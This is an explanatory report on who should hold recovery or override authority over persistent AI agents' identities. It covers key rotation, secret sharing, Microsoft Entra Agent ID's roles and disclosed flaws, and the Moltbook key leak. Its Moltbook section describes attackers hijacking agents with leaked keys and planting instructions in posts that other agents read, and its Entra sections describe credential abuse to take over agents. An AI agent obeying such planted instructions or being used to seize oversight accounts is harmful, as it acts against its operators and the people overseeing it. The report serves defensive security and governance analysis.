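# Who should hold recovery or override authority over a long-lived AI agent's identity

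## What an agent's identity consists of and who could control it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over time, through software tools and online accounts, with limited human supervision. Many agents exist for a single task, but others run for months under one name and accumulate keys, permissions, a reputation and sometimes money under it. Someone has to be able to restore control after the owner loses the keys or a thief takes them, and to stop the agent when it does harm. Whoever has that power can usually also take over the agent, silence it or act in its name, and there is no settled practice for who should have it.

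Suppose a bicycle maker has run one such agent, buyer-7, for a year. Buyer-7 compares quotes for tyres and bearings, emails suppliers and places orders of up to $20,000. The bicycle maker is its operator, the organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. The platform is the cloud company that hosts buyer-7 and issues its account. The suppliers are relying parties, which have to decide whether to accept that each order comes from buyer-7.

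The company's agent consists of five things: an identifier, credentials, permissions, memory and a model. The identifier is the public name buyer-7, a lasting label to which the order history and reputation attach. Under *RFC 6749 OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that lets a program use someone's account on another service, a software client's identifier is not a secret, and a server must not accept it alone as proof of who is calling. To prove its identity, the agent needs a credential, such as a key, token or certificate. The permissions, such as the $20,000 limit and the right to read the stock database, are entries in other systems' records. The memory is a store of files about late deliveries, open orders and promises made in March. The model is the large language model that reads all this and produces the next action. The bicycle maker rents it from an AI company, as thousands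 of other customers do.

The identifier is worth protecting because the agent's track record is attached to it. A supplier gives buyer-7 thirty days to pay because buyer-7 has a year of paid invoices. *Synergy* (2026), which describes a general-purpose agent for open networks, likewise argues that without a lasting identity, every dealing starts with no history and nobody can delegate work based on a track record.

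### What can change while the agent stays the same

An agent's stored identity can survive a change of model. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, moved a working agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then moved its conversations from Slack to Telegram. The identity record, the memory and 22 past task numbers all survived the moves. The test covered only one agent and its stored records, so it doesn't show how much the agent's behavior changed. Ada, a persistent agent that *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes, runs on a Claude model and also keeps its identity and memory entirely outside the model's weights, as text that software feeds in at each call.

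An agent can also keep its identity when its credentials change. *SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity system for people and long-lived agents in which an identity stays the same through a new credential, different client software, an ended login session, a move to another machine, or a suspension. An agent that gains or loses permissions is still the same agent, just as an employee would be the same person.

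It is harder to say whether memory is part of an agent's identity. Zhao and Zhao allow memory to grow or change format but count a silent reset as a break in continuity, whereas Wang and colleagues base sameness on the identity record alone. Both views have merit. If buyer-7's memory is wiped, a supplier waiting for payment still regards it as the same agent and expects it to pay, but to the employee who spent a year teaching it the trade, it is effectively a new agent. Questions of control are closer to the supplier's concern, so the identifier is the better basis for identity here. However, anyone who can edit the memory can change what the agent does without needing its keys.

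None of the five parts alone settles which copy of an agent is the real one. If someone copies buyer-7's files to a second server, both copies have the same name and memories, and will give the same answers about who they are. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for persistent identity, treats an agent's declared identity as separate from cryptographic proof. For Zhao and Zhao, the real continuation is the copy that has authority to continue, and in their design people grant that authority unless they deliberately delegate it. Their software can hold back an old copy that cooperates, but it can't stop a hostile copy with working credentials, so someone outside has to cancel those credentials. Which buyer-7 is the real one therefore depends on a record that somebody controls.

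### Keys, signatures and rotation

Many credentials are bearer secrets, which give access to whoever presents them. An API key, a long password that a program sends with each request, works this way. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the service receiving the key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity of its own. When agents share a key, cancelling it stops all of them. Otsuka and colleagues also note that the project on agent identity at NIST, the US standards agency, had so far produced a concept paper but no implementation guidance.

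A public-key signature proves possession of a secret without sending it:

1. The agent's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that anyone may have.
2. The supplier's server sends a fresh random number.
3. The agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature over that number and the order.
4. The supplier checks the signature with the public key. The check passes only if the matching private key produced the signature, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

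The fresh number stops an eavesdropper from reusing an old signature. The supplier learns that someone used the key, but not who used it or whether the agent chose the order for a reason its operator would approve.

The supplier also needs to know which public key belongs to buyer-7, so somebody must keep a record linking the identifier to its current key. To rotate the key, the operator generates a new pair, signs an instruction to replace the old public key, and sends it to whoever keeps the record. Relying parties that consult the record then refuse the old key. Careful operators sign these instructions with a separate rotation key, which they keep offline, while the signing key for daily orders sits on the server where the agent works. A thief who steals the signing key can place orders until somebody notices, but one who steals the rotation key can replace every other key and take control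 of the agent's identity.

### Three powers, often in one key

Recovery returns control of an identity to its rightful holder after loss or theft. The bicycle maker needs it when the machine holding buyer-7's key fails. Suspension stops an identity from acting and can be reversed. The company needs it when buyer-7 starts ordering thousands of saddles. Override changes or uses an identity against the wishes of its current holder, as when a platform employee logs in as buyer-7 and cancels an order that the bicycle maker wants.

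Suspension differs from revocation, which permanently cancels a credential or permission. Surapani and colleagues recommend four states for an agent's record (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that stopping an agent does not delete it or the evidence of what it did.

One key tends to carry all three powers because they are nearly the same operation to a computer. For example, suppose a rotation key can replace buyer-7's signing key. Its holder can recover buyer-7 by installing a new signing key and giving it to the bicycle maker, stop buyer-7 by installing a key that nobody holds, or order bearings in buyer-7's name by installing their own key. The record shows a valid instruction in each case. Recovery after a theft is also an override, because the current holder is the thief, who objects to it.

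Suspension is easier to separate from recovery and override than those two are from each other. A person can stop an agent without being able to sign orders, so a design can grant only the power to stop it. Recovery and override differ only in who is entitled to the agent, which depends on people and contracts and cannot be established by checking a signature. Designers can add a challenge window, a fixed time during which the existing holder can still cancel or undo a change of control, but someone has to watch for such changes during that time.

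### The old key back, or a new key

Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026) distinguish two kinds of recovery in *SoK*, a review of 77 designs for recovering cryptographic keys. Secret-restoring recovery rebuilds the same key from a backup. Control-restoring recovery transfers control of the account to a different key without restoring the old one.

If a key is lost but not stolen, the operator can either restore it or issue a new one. Restoring it is easier because relying parties don't have to learn a new key. After a theft, restoring the old key achieves very little because the thief still has a copy. The bicycle maker and the thief could both sign as buyer-7, and suppliers couldn't tell their orders apart. Only issuing a new key and cancelling the old one stops the thief from signing as buyer-7. An operator often can't know whether a laptop left on a train was lost or stolen, so it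 makes sense to assume theft.

Changing the key works only if the identifier can outlive it, which is impossible where the system computes the identifier from the key itself, as with an ordinary cryptocurrency address. Every other means of access must also be closed. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues warn that old backup keys and recovery phrases can still control an account after its owner has installed a new key. Recovery codes, which NIST defines as secrets issued to let people back into an account when they can no longer log in, pose the same risk. Someone who steals a forgotten code could use it to get into the account even after the key has been changed.

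### Access tokens and refresh tokens

Buyer-7 also has to use outside services, such as the company's email provider, which it does with tokens as Hardt describes. An employee approves the connection once, and the provider's authorization server issues the agent's software an access token and usually a refresh token. The software sends the access token with each request to read or send mail. When that token expires, the mail server returns an error, and the software uses the refresh token to get a new access token from the authorization server. Renewal requires no human action, so one approval can keep an agent connected for a year.

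Some access tokens contain their own permissions in a form the mail server can verify without contacting another system. This is fast, but it means cancelling the approval may have no effect until the last access token expires.

A refresh token is more useful to a thief than an access token, because the thief can use it to keep getting new access tokens. The 2025 security guidance from the IETF, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, describes one defence, in which the authorization server replaces the refresh token at every use and cancels the previous one. If a thief and the rightful client both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a cancelled token, and the server will detect a breach. The server can't determine which of them is the thief, so it cancels the current token too, and the rightful client has to get a new approval from a person. Software can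 detect that two parties claim one identity, but a person with authority from outside the system has to decide between them, and the same will be true of most disputes over an agent.

### Splitting a key between several people

If only one copy of a rotation key exists, a single breakdown or sudden death can destroy it, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Shamir (1979) described this problem in *How to Share a Secret*. The paper proposes dividing the key into *n* pieces so that any *t* of them can rebuild it, while *t* − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

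The trick is school geometry. Two points fix a straight line. Let the secret be 7, choose a slope at random, say 4, and draw the line *q*(*x*) = 7 + 4*x*. Give three people the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can draw the line, follow it back to *x* = 0 and read off 7. One person alone has a single point, and through a single point runs a line to every possible secret. To require three people, use a parabola. In general the secret is the constant term of a random polynomial of degree *t* − 1:

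*q*(*x*) = secret + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₜ₋₁*x*ᵗ⁻¹

Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number larger than both the secret and *n*, so every possible secret is equally likely to someone holding *t* − 1 pieces.

If any three of five pieces are enough to use the key, it survives the loss of any two and the theft of any two. In Shamir's example, which would suit buyer-7 well, a company that signs its cheques digitally gives each executive a card with one piece. The signing machine needs any three cards, so a dishonest executive must find two accomplices. The choice of *t* also determines how many holders can block the others, since any *n* − *t* + 1 can do so by refusing. One weakness is that everybody has to trust the machine, which briefly assembles the whole key before destroying it. Newer threshold signature schemes produce the signature from the pieces without assembling the key.

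### Who could hold the power

Six kinds of holder come up, in existing systems or in proposals.

- The operator answers for what the agent does, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that it can end an agent's authority by cancelling its credentials and those of its sub-agents, whether or not the agent cooperates. But stopping a busy agent can cost the operator a lot of money, so the switch would sit with the party that has most reason to hesitate.
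- The platform carries the agent's actions and can stop them within moments, even when the operator is asleep or has gone out of business. It holds the same power over every other agent it hosts, so one break-in or one dishonest employee endangers all of them.
- Guardians, people or services that the holder names in advance to approve a recovery, can bring an agent back after its operator has lost everything, and no single one of them can take it. They can also collude, fall for an impostor or fail to answer when the operator needs them.
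- Appointed custodians hold a key or pieces of it in escrow, for release under stated conditions, and can be independent of both operator and platform, with formal duties and audits. Their store of keys is an obvious target for thieves, and for governments that want access without the holder's consent.
- A regulator can act for people whom the agent harms and who have no contract with anyone involved, including when the operator refuses to stop. It is also far from the facts, and whatever technical route lets it in could let a thief in, or a government that wants a critic's agent silenced.
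- The agent itself could hold its only keys, and then no outsider could seize it or shut it up. Nor could anyone rescue it or stop it, and since agents have no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues note, there might be nobody to hold responsible.

### Wrongful recovery and lockout

Every arrangement can fail by giving the identity to someone with no right to it (wrongful recovery) or by permanently leaving the rightful holder without control (lockout). Becerra Sanchez and colleagues call protection against wrongful recovery "safety" and protection against lockout "liveness". They find that measures for liveness often create opportunities for abuse, because an attacker can bribe or trick an added helper or steal an added backup.

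A made-up calculation shows how steep the trade can be. Suppose buyer-7 has five guardians. When a thief asks them to approve a recovery, each has a 5% chance of agreeing. When the real owner asks, each has a 10% chance of being out of reach. If the guardians' failures are independent, the number of approvals required gives these odds:

| Approvals required | Thief succeeds | Owner cannot recover |
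|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |

The assumption that guardians are independent is optimistic. Five guardians who all work for the bicycle maker share an email system, so someone who broke into it could deceive all five or block their messages.

A simple way to ease the tradeoff is to need recovery less often. NIST recommends that services encourage people to keep at least two separate means of logging in, so that losing one doesn't lock them out. Suspension also helps if someone can use it quickly. If buyer-7 can't place orders while people check a claim to it, the check can take a week without giving a thief a week of spending. A week's stop is tolerable for an agent that buys bicycle parts, but much less so for one that runs a hospital's drug supply. The hospital agent's operator might reasonably accept a higher risk of wrongful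 recovery to regain control within the hour.

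## Microsoft Entra Agent ID: the employer's directory holds the power

Most companies keep a directory, a central record of who works there, which accounts they have and what each account may open. When an employee forgets a password or resigns, an administrator deals with it in the directory. Microsoft's directory service, Entra ID, gives each customer organisation a separate area called a tenant. Entra Agent ID adds AI agents to the tenant alongside the staff, so the employer, which also operates the agents, controls them much as it controls employees' accounts.

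Agent ID is already widely used. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, a spring 2026 report by the security company Silverfort, found that slightly more than half of the company's customers' tenants used agent identities, and almost half of those had over 100. Agent ID was still in preview then, and Microsoft has since made it generally available. The number of agent identities will probably grow without anyone deciding that it should. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reported in November 2026 that every new agent from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, gets an Entra identity, and that customers can't opt out.

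The general release covers agent identities, the division of roles between people, the rules on what agents may access and the routines for replacing people who leave. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a running log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists the policies for catching neglected agents and the monitoring alerts for agent sign-ins as previews. Microsoft also labels its step-by-step screens for creating an agent a preview.

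### Where the credential sits

Suppose the bicycle maker registers buyer-7 in its tenant. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes four kinds of object that Entra may create for it:

- The blueprint is a template for a type of agent, such as "purchasing agents". It holds the credential.
- The blueprint principal represents the blueprint inside one tenant and creates the agents there.
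- The agent identity is buyer-7's own entry, to which its permissions attach. One blueprint can have up to 250 of these in each tenant.
- The agent user is an optional account of the kind that employees have, with a mailbox and access to Teams, Microsoft's chat service. Buyer-7 could use one to email suppliers.

Buyer-7 has no password or key of its own. When Compass Security (2026) tried to add a credential directly to an agent identity, Entra offered no way to do it. Buyer-7's software logs in with the blueprint's credential instead, in two steps:

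1. It presents the credential and names buyer-7 as the agent it wants to act as. Entra returns a token for the blueprint principal.
2. It exchanges that token for a second one, in buyer-7's name, which works for one service, such as the company's email.

If the software names buyer-8 in the first step, it gets a token for buyer-8, so the blueprint's credential works for every agent made from that blueprint. One benefit of Microsoft's design is that an intruder who gains control of one agent's entry can't add a new credential there. But the bicycle maker can't change buyer-7's credential alone. If a thief copies the credential from buyer-7's server and the company disables only buyer-7, the thief can continue as buyer-8. To stop the thief, the company has to disable the whole blueprint or replace the credential for all its purchasing agents. Bertram (2026), in *Entra Agent IDs*, therefore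 recommends a separate blueprint for each group of agents that a company would trust to the same degree.

The right to change a blueprint's credential serves the same purpose as a rotation key. Because the right is an entry in the directory, its holder can't misplace it, and an administrator can reassign it if the holder falls ill.

### Who can do what to buyer-7

Microsoft divides control of an agent among several people. An owner is a technical administrator, such as the engineer who set buyer-7 up. A sponsor, who here might be the head of purchasing, is accountable for the agent's purpose. A manager is the person the agent reports to in the company's hierarchy. Anyone with the Agent ID Administrator role in the directory can manage every agent in the tenant.

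| Action | Owner | Sponsor | Manager | Agent ID Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable buyer-7 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Re-enable it | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Delete it, with 30 days to restore it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Restore it | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Replace the credential | Only an owner of the blueprint | No | No | Yes |
| Create another agent from the blueprint | Only an owner of the blueprint | No | No | Yes |

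A tenant setting lets any user create a new blueprint. When it is off, only Agent ID Administrators and people with a developer role can. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* (Nair, 2026) describes changes that Microsoft planned for November 2026 to the default rules on registering blueprints.

Microsoft's documentation used to list re-enabling an agent among the sponsor's powers, and *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records the correction in September. A sponsor who stops an agent by mistake now has to ask an owner or an administrator to restart it. The head of purchasing can therefore halt buyer-7 on a Sunday night without gaining the ability to place orders in its name.

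Sponsors can also delete agents, which is riskier. Entra keeps a deleted agent for 30 days, during which an owner or administrator can restore it. This period is a kind of challenge window, but an owner can bypass it by deleting the agent permanently. Deleting a blueprint is more drastic because, according to Microsoft, a background task then deletes all the agents made from it. Those agents can also be restored within 30 days.

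Disabling an agent prevents users from reaching it and stops Entra from issuing it new tokens, though tokens it already has may keep working for a while, according to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026). Administrators can also disable a whole blueprint or block every agent in the tenant. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* warns that blocking all agents can break Microsoft's own products and drive teams to run agents under less visible kinds of account. The block relies on Conditional Access, Entra's rules about who may log in and under what conditions. It has no effect when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in employee, because Entra then applies the rules for the employee instead of those for agents.

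Microsoft also has some power over its customers' agents. Rencore, which sells software for auditing Microsoft tenants, describes a status that Microsoft gives an agent identity after detecting malicious activity or a breach of its services agreement. Rencore treats an agent with that status as still able to get tokens until the customer also disables it. If that is right, stopping the agent depends on the customer's administrators, which is a problem if one of them is responsible for the misuse.

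### When the sponsor leaves

Entra requires each new agent identity to have a sponsor but not an owner. An employee who creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor becomes its sponsor. In Copilot Studio, the sponsor is normally whoever built the agent. Simform, a software company, found no documented setting for changing this default across the organisation. As a result, an agent may depend on one person who can stop it but can't restart it.

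Suppose that person is the head of purchasing and resigns. Microsoft gives conflicting accounts of what happens next. Its general guide to managing agents says Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. Its instructions for lifecycle workflows, which are routines that run when an employee changes jobs or leaves, list this transfer as a task an administrator has to select. Simform noticed the conflict and concluded that sponsorship moves only if an administrator has set up the task. Elsewhere, Microsoft warns that the transfer happens without the workflows, but nobody is notified.

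A company can settle this point for its own tenant by testing with a dummy agent. Whatever the result, it needs the workflow. Without it, buyer-7 would become what administrators call an orphaned agent, with either no sponsor or one who has never heard of it. It would still have its permissions and would go on ordering tyres.

Resignations are only one cause. *Troubleshooting*, a practitioner's guide to governing Entra agents, has emergency procedures for three others: someone who sponsored many agents leaves, a reorganisation means many agents need new sponsors at once, or the link to the personnel system fails, so Entra isn't updated when people leave. A company can reduce the risk by making a group the sponsor. Every member can then disable and delete the agent, but each may assume that somebody else is watching it.

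Expiry dates are a better safeguard. Entra can grant permissions in bundles (access packages) that lapse unless someone renews them. The sponsor gets a warning and can ask for an extension, which needs fresh approval. If no sponsor asks, buyer-7 loses the permissions and its orders stop. That would inconvenience the bicycle maker, but it would also make people find out who is responsible for the agent. Permissions that an administrator grants directly don't lapse this way.

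The inactivity policy, still in preview, notifies an agent's owners after 60 idle days, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. It should remove abandoned experiments, but it would not catch buyer-7 if it were orphaned, because it is active every day. Another preview feature suits that case better because it lets administrators set a minimum number of sponsors for an agent and require people to reconfirm periodically that the agent should exist.

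### One credential for many companies' agents

The bicycle maker might rent buyer-7 from a software vendor instead of building it. The vendor then publishes the blueprint in its own tenant, and each customer creates agents from that blueprint. The agents and their permissions are in the customers' tenants, but the credential stays with the vendor.

Datadog Security Labs pointed out in June 2026 that anyone who can add a credential to the vendor's blueprint can act as every agent made from it, in every customer's tenant, with whatever permissions those customers have granted. With 40 customers and the maximum of 250 agents each, one credential would give control of 10,000 agents. Ordinary third-party applications carry the same kind of risk, and Datadog compares it with the Midnight Blizzard attack, in which intruders used a compromised application in one tenant to gain high privileges in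 another. A blueprint makes the damage larger because it can have many identities in each tenant, while an ordinary application has one.

The vendor has too much authority here, and the customer can do little about it. The bicycle maker's administrators can disable buyer-7 or reduce its permissions, but they can't see or replace the credential that controls it. In the last part of its series, published in July, Datadog Security Labs showed that sign-in logs record when a vendor's blueprint logs in with a plain secret, the least safe type of credential. A credential that an intruder has added but not yet used doesn't appear in those logs.

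Microsoft has nothing to patch, since this is how the product works. Datadog mainly advises customers to ask the vendor for a copy of the blueprint that they can create in their own tenant, and otherwise to treat any permission given to the agent as given to the vendor. Under the first option, the bicycle maker holds the credential and has to look after it. Some vendors will presumably refuse, because updating one blueprint is much less work than updating 40.

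A powerful agent can also endanger the directory. Microsoft bars agents from the Global Administrator role, which controls the whole tenant. But when Datadog published its July article, an agent could still hold permission to change any user's login methods, including a Global Administrator's. Someone who controlled such an agent could therefore take over the accounts of the people meant to oversee it. In November, Bertram still listed gaps in the limits on agents' permissions among the ways to gain control of a tenant.

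### An administrator role that reached too far

Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role so that a company could put someone in charge of its agents without giving them power over everything else. Entra stores an agent identity as a type of service principal, the directory's account for a piece of software. Silverfort found that the role's right to change who owns an agent also worked on other service principals. A person with the role could, for example, become the owner of the backup software's account, add a credential to it and log in as that software.

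In a demonstration, Silverfort used the role to take over a service principal with Global Administrator rights. About 99% of the tenants it examined had at least one highly privileged service principal, although few had assigned the new role to anyone yet. Entra's administration screens also did not mark the role as privileged, so a company could easily have assigned it without much thought.

Silverfort identified the flaw on 24 February 2026 and reported it on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed it on 26 March and had finished rolling out the fix by 9 April. The role can no longer change the owners of service principals unrelated to agents. But Datadog notes that it can still, by design, add credentials to any blueprint in the tenant. One person with the role can therefore act as every agent built on the tenant's own blueprints, including agents that other companies have created from them.

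### Is the employer the right holder?

The best reason to give the employer this power is that it pays for the agent's mistakes. If buyer-7 orders thousands of saddles, the suppliers will bill the bicycle maker. The company also knows what buyer-7 is for, and that a large order for bearings is normal in March but odd in August. It can stop the agent without anyone's permission. *Surfing the AI Wave*, a Microsoft blog post (Simons, 2025), stresses how hard it is to manage large numbers of agents. A central directory does make it possible to find and disable a hundred of them in an afternoon.

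Recovery is easy too. If the server with the credential is destroyed, an owner of the blueprint installs a new credential, and buyer-7 keeps its name, permissions and mailbox. The employer would be locked out only if every owner and administrator lost access at once.

But the people who can stop an agent often aren't the ones who know what stopping it would do. Microsoft makes this point to global administrators. If an agent misbehaves without posing a security risk, it advises them to contact the people who run the agent before doing anything, and to stop it only if it is causing active harm. This is sensible, but an administrator on the night shift may hesitate to stop buyer-7 even as it orders its thousandth saddle. The sponsor can also disable the agent, but this helps only if the sponsor is awake and has noticed the problem. In July 2026, Datadog quoted a notice from Microsoft that all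 its risk detections for agents were offline, so automatic warnings could not fill the gap at that time.

Insider fraud is a more serious objection. An owner of the blueprint could add a second credential, log in as buyer-7 from home and have $15,000 of bearings sent to a friend's garage. The supplier would see a normal order from a customer that always pays. Entra's logs would record the new credential and the login, so the company could catch the owner if somebody else reads them. A thief who tricks one administrator into giving up a login could do the same with any agent in the tenant.

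A supplier that depends on buyer-7 has no role in the bicycle maker's directory. It can't object to the agent's deletion, and Entra won't notify it if buyer-7 gets a new owner or credential. This matters more for an agent that people trust because of its own record than for buyer-7, because buyer-7's supplier has a contract with a company it can sue. For example, a shop that owned a popular price-comparison agent could keep the agent's name and quietly make it favour the shop's own goods, and the directory would handle this like any routine update.

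Despite these objections, the employer seems the right holder of recovery or override authority over agents that do the company's own business. The insider problem is then how to keep any single employee from having all of that authority.

### Limits on administrators and what they cost

Two-person approval means that a change takes effect only after a second person agrees to it. This stops a lone insider, or a thief with one stolen login, from making the change, but it can cause delays. If each of two administrators answers the phone at night nine times out of ten, independently of the other, at least one is available 99% of the time but both only 81% of the time. It makes sense to require two people for new credentials, restorations and permanent deletions, but to let one person disable an agent, since a colleague can easily reverse that in the morning. Approval also stops being a useful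 check if the second person gets 20 requests a day and stops reading them.

With just-in-time rights, administrators have no privileged role until they request one for a particular task, and the role expires after an hour or two. Microsoft sells this as Privileged Identity Management, which needs a more expensive licence. An administrator who needs the role for two hours a week has it for 1.2% of the time, so someone who steals the login will usually find the role inactive. An attacker who has taken over the administrator's computer can request the role too, unless someone else must approve it. Requesting the role also delays the response to an emergency by minutes.

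Just-in-time rights for administrators also don't limit owners, who can manage their agents and blueprints without any administrator role and remain owners until someone removes them. Entra doesn't accept groups as owners, so a company can't make ownership temporary by giving people temporary membership of an owning group. It could leave its blueprints without owners, but then its administrators would have to do all the routine work on them.

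Emergency accounts address the opposite danger, that nobody can get in. Such an account has full control of the tenant, and the company keeps its credential in a safe in case the normal login system fails or a badly written access rule blocks every administrator. The account has to be exempt from those rules so that they can't block it too, but this means a burglar who opens the safe faces fewer obstacles than someone who steals an ordinary administrator's password. The company needs to get an alert whenever anyone uses the account, and to test it a few times a year. It can keep a security key in the safe and give the PIN to someone who can't open the safe, so that nobody can use the account alone, but then it has to reach two people during an emergency.

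## Moltbook: a platform that held every agent's key

An agent that deals with strangers often needs an account outside its employer's directory, and the platform that issues the account can usually revoke it. Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, where AI agents post and humans are only supposed to watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Within four days, security researchers found that anyone could copy every agent's key.

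### Registering and claiming an agent

Suppose the bicycle maker lets buyer-7 join Moltbook to swap tips about suppliers with other companies' agents. Buyer-7's software sends the site a name and a description, and Moltbook returns an API key, a verification code and a link for claiming the agent. Buyer-7 passes the link to an employee, who posts a verification message from an X account. These are the only steps required in an early copy of the site's instructions on Playbooks, a directory of add-ons for agents. In gagan3221's *moltbook*, a copy from after the leak, the employee must first confirm an email address, which then works as a login.

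Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) treated a claim through X as confirmation that the person owned the agent, and let each X account claim one agent. Proof of ownership therefore depended on X, a separate company. If X closed the employee's account, the bicycle maker could lose its proof even if Moltbook did nothing.

The API key is a bearer secret, so any software that has it can post, comment, vote, send private messages, edit the agent's profile and run any communities the agent has founded. The instructions for agents include the warning "Your API key is your identity." At launch, the owner had no stronger credential. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication* describes a site with no login page for owners and no way to recover a lost key. A broken hard disk could have locked the bicycle maker out, even without an attack on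 Moltbook.

Moltbook also had a form of control over agents that didn't depend on keys. The programmer Simon Willison explains that people install Moltbook by sending their agent a link to a file of instructions on the site. The later copy of that file includes an instruction to fetch a second file every 30 minutes and follow it. Whoever controls the website can edit that second file and so influence what agents do on their owners' computers.

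### The open database

Moltbook stored its records with Supabase, a hosted database service. Websites that use Supabase often include a public key in the code they send to visitors' browsers. This is safe if the site has row-level security, a set of rules on which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook, whose code Schlicht had left entirely to AI, lacked those rules. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* recounts how the security company's researchers found the public key within minutes of browsing the site. When they used it to request agents' names and API keys, the database answered as if they were administrators. They could read:

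- about 1.5 million agents' API keys, along with the tokens and codes for claiming agents
- 35,000 email addresses
- the records of about 17,000 human owners
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some containing keys to outside services such as OpenAI's.

Wiz calculates that each owner had 88 agents on average. Since Moltbook's terms allowed only one claimed agent per X account, most of the 1.5 million agents probably had no verified owner. A person could register millions of agents with a short script.

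A stranger with buyer-7's key could have announced that a tyre supplier was bankrupt, or written privately to other agents to ask what their companies pay for bearings. Editing an existing post didn't require the agent's key, because the database also accepted changes from anyone. Wiz demonstrated this by rewriting a post. An attacker could have used the same method to plant instructions in posts that thousands of agents would read.

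Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who found the flaw independently, showed it to reporters at 404 Media. With permission, they used it to change O'Reilly's Moltbook account for their article *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. O'Reilly pointed out that the database also held the key of an agent belonging to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with 1.9 million followers on X. A thief could have used the key to promote a cryptocurrency scam in Karpathy's name, and many readers would never have seen the correction.

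Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook closed access to the tables of agents and owners 83 minutes later, but strangers could still edit posts until 00:44. Wiz then found more exposed tables, and Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. The repair was fast for a weekend night, but the site had been open to the public since the previous Wednesday.

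### Resetting the keys

Closing the database did not invalidate any keys that somebody had already copied. Moltbook therefore went offline for a time and reset every agent's key, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. The reset locked out anyone with a copied key, as well as the owners, who had no other way to log in.

O'Reilly had seen this problem coming and, according to BeyondMachines, suggested two ways to give out new keys. Moltbook could let each agent exchange its old key for a new one during a grace period, or it could email new keys to the owners. The first option would have been dangerous because anyone who had copied the database also had the old keys, and a script could exchange them before most owners heard of the leak. A thief who exchanged a key before its owner did would have had the only valid one, so the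 reset would have made the theft permanent.

Email was safer but didn't reach everyone. On GitHub, an account called hephaestus-forge-clawbot wrote that agents with no email address on file had no way to get a new key. Their owners couldn't register again either, because Moltbook had already tied their X accounts to the old agents. The post mentions dozens of such agents and links to nine complaints. The true number may be higher, since many owners would have given up without complaining.

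Volunteers proposed fixes. By 2 February, bablu4195-1 (2026) had submitted code that would issue a new key after checking the owner's X account. According to hephaestus-forge-clawbot, that code accepted whatever X identity the requester typed in. Anyone could have typed Karpathy's and received the key to Karpathy's agent, so a tool for ending lockouts would have allowed wrongful recovery of every claimed agent on the site. The replacement that hephaestus-forge-clawbot proposed works as follows:

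1. Someone enters the agent's name and gets a link that expires after an hour. Each internet address can make three requests an hour.
2. The person opens the link and logs in to X, which confirms to Moltbook which account it is.
3. If that account is the one that claimed the agent, Moltbook issues a new key and cancels the old one at once.

The new key takes effect without a challenge window. A reviewer suggested emailing the owner after each recovery. This would at least alert an owner whose X account had been hacked, if Moltbook had their email address.

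Moltbook's later instructions describe an owner dashboard where a person who has logged in by email can replace a lost or stolen key. Owners who claimed an agent before the email step existed could add an address by having the agent request a set-up link and then confirming their X account. The instructions recommend this process to agents that have lost their key, but the request requires a working key, so it helps owners who prepare in advance and not those whom the reset had already locked out.

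At some point Moltbook began requiring human owners to set up the dashboard in advance. An agent's activity log on ChatBotKit, a service for running agents, shows Moltbook refusing ordinary requests until the owner does this, although the agent's key still works for the set-up request. Requiring owners to arrange recovery before they need it is a good rule, and it would have prevented most of the lockouts if Moltbook had applied it from the first day.

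### Telling the owner from a thief

After a leak like this, Moltbook can't rely on secrets that were in its own database. If the bicycle maker and a thief both ask for buyer-7's new key, Moltbook needs evidence the thief couldn't have copied to tell them apart.

| Evidence | Could the thief have it? | Could the owner lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| The old API key | Yes, from the database | Yes, if the machine that stored it failed |
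| The claim token or verification code | Yes, from the database | Yes, if nobody saved it |
| Knowledge of the agent's private messages | Yes, from the database | Yes, if nobody kept a copy |
| Access to the owner's email | Only by breaking into the mailbox | Yes, if Moltbook never had an address |
| Access to the X account that claimed the agent | Only by breaking into X as well | Yes, if the account is closed or nobody claimed the agent |

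The X account is the best of these for an agent that somebody had claimed before the leak. But Moltbook's record of which X account owned each agent was in the same database, and Wiz reports that strangers could at first write to every table. An intruder could therefore have replaced the bicycle maker's X account with their own, and even a secure login through X would then have confirmed the wrong person. Moltbook could check for this by comparing its records with a backup from before the leak, or with the public verification messages on X, which nobody could edit through Moltbook's database.

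Unclaimed agents are harder, because a stranger with a leaked claim token could presumably have claimed someone else's agent using their own X account. Moltbook's records would then correctly show the stranger as the first and only person to claim it. The person who registered the agent might have proof on their own computer, such as a registration log, but a member of staff would have to judge it. With over a million unclaimed agents, most of them probably worthless, it would be reasonable to do this only for agents with a real history.

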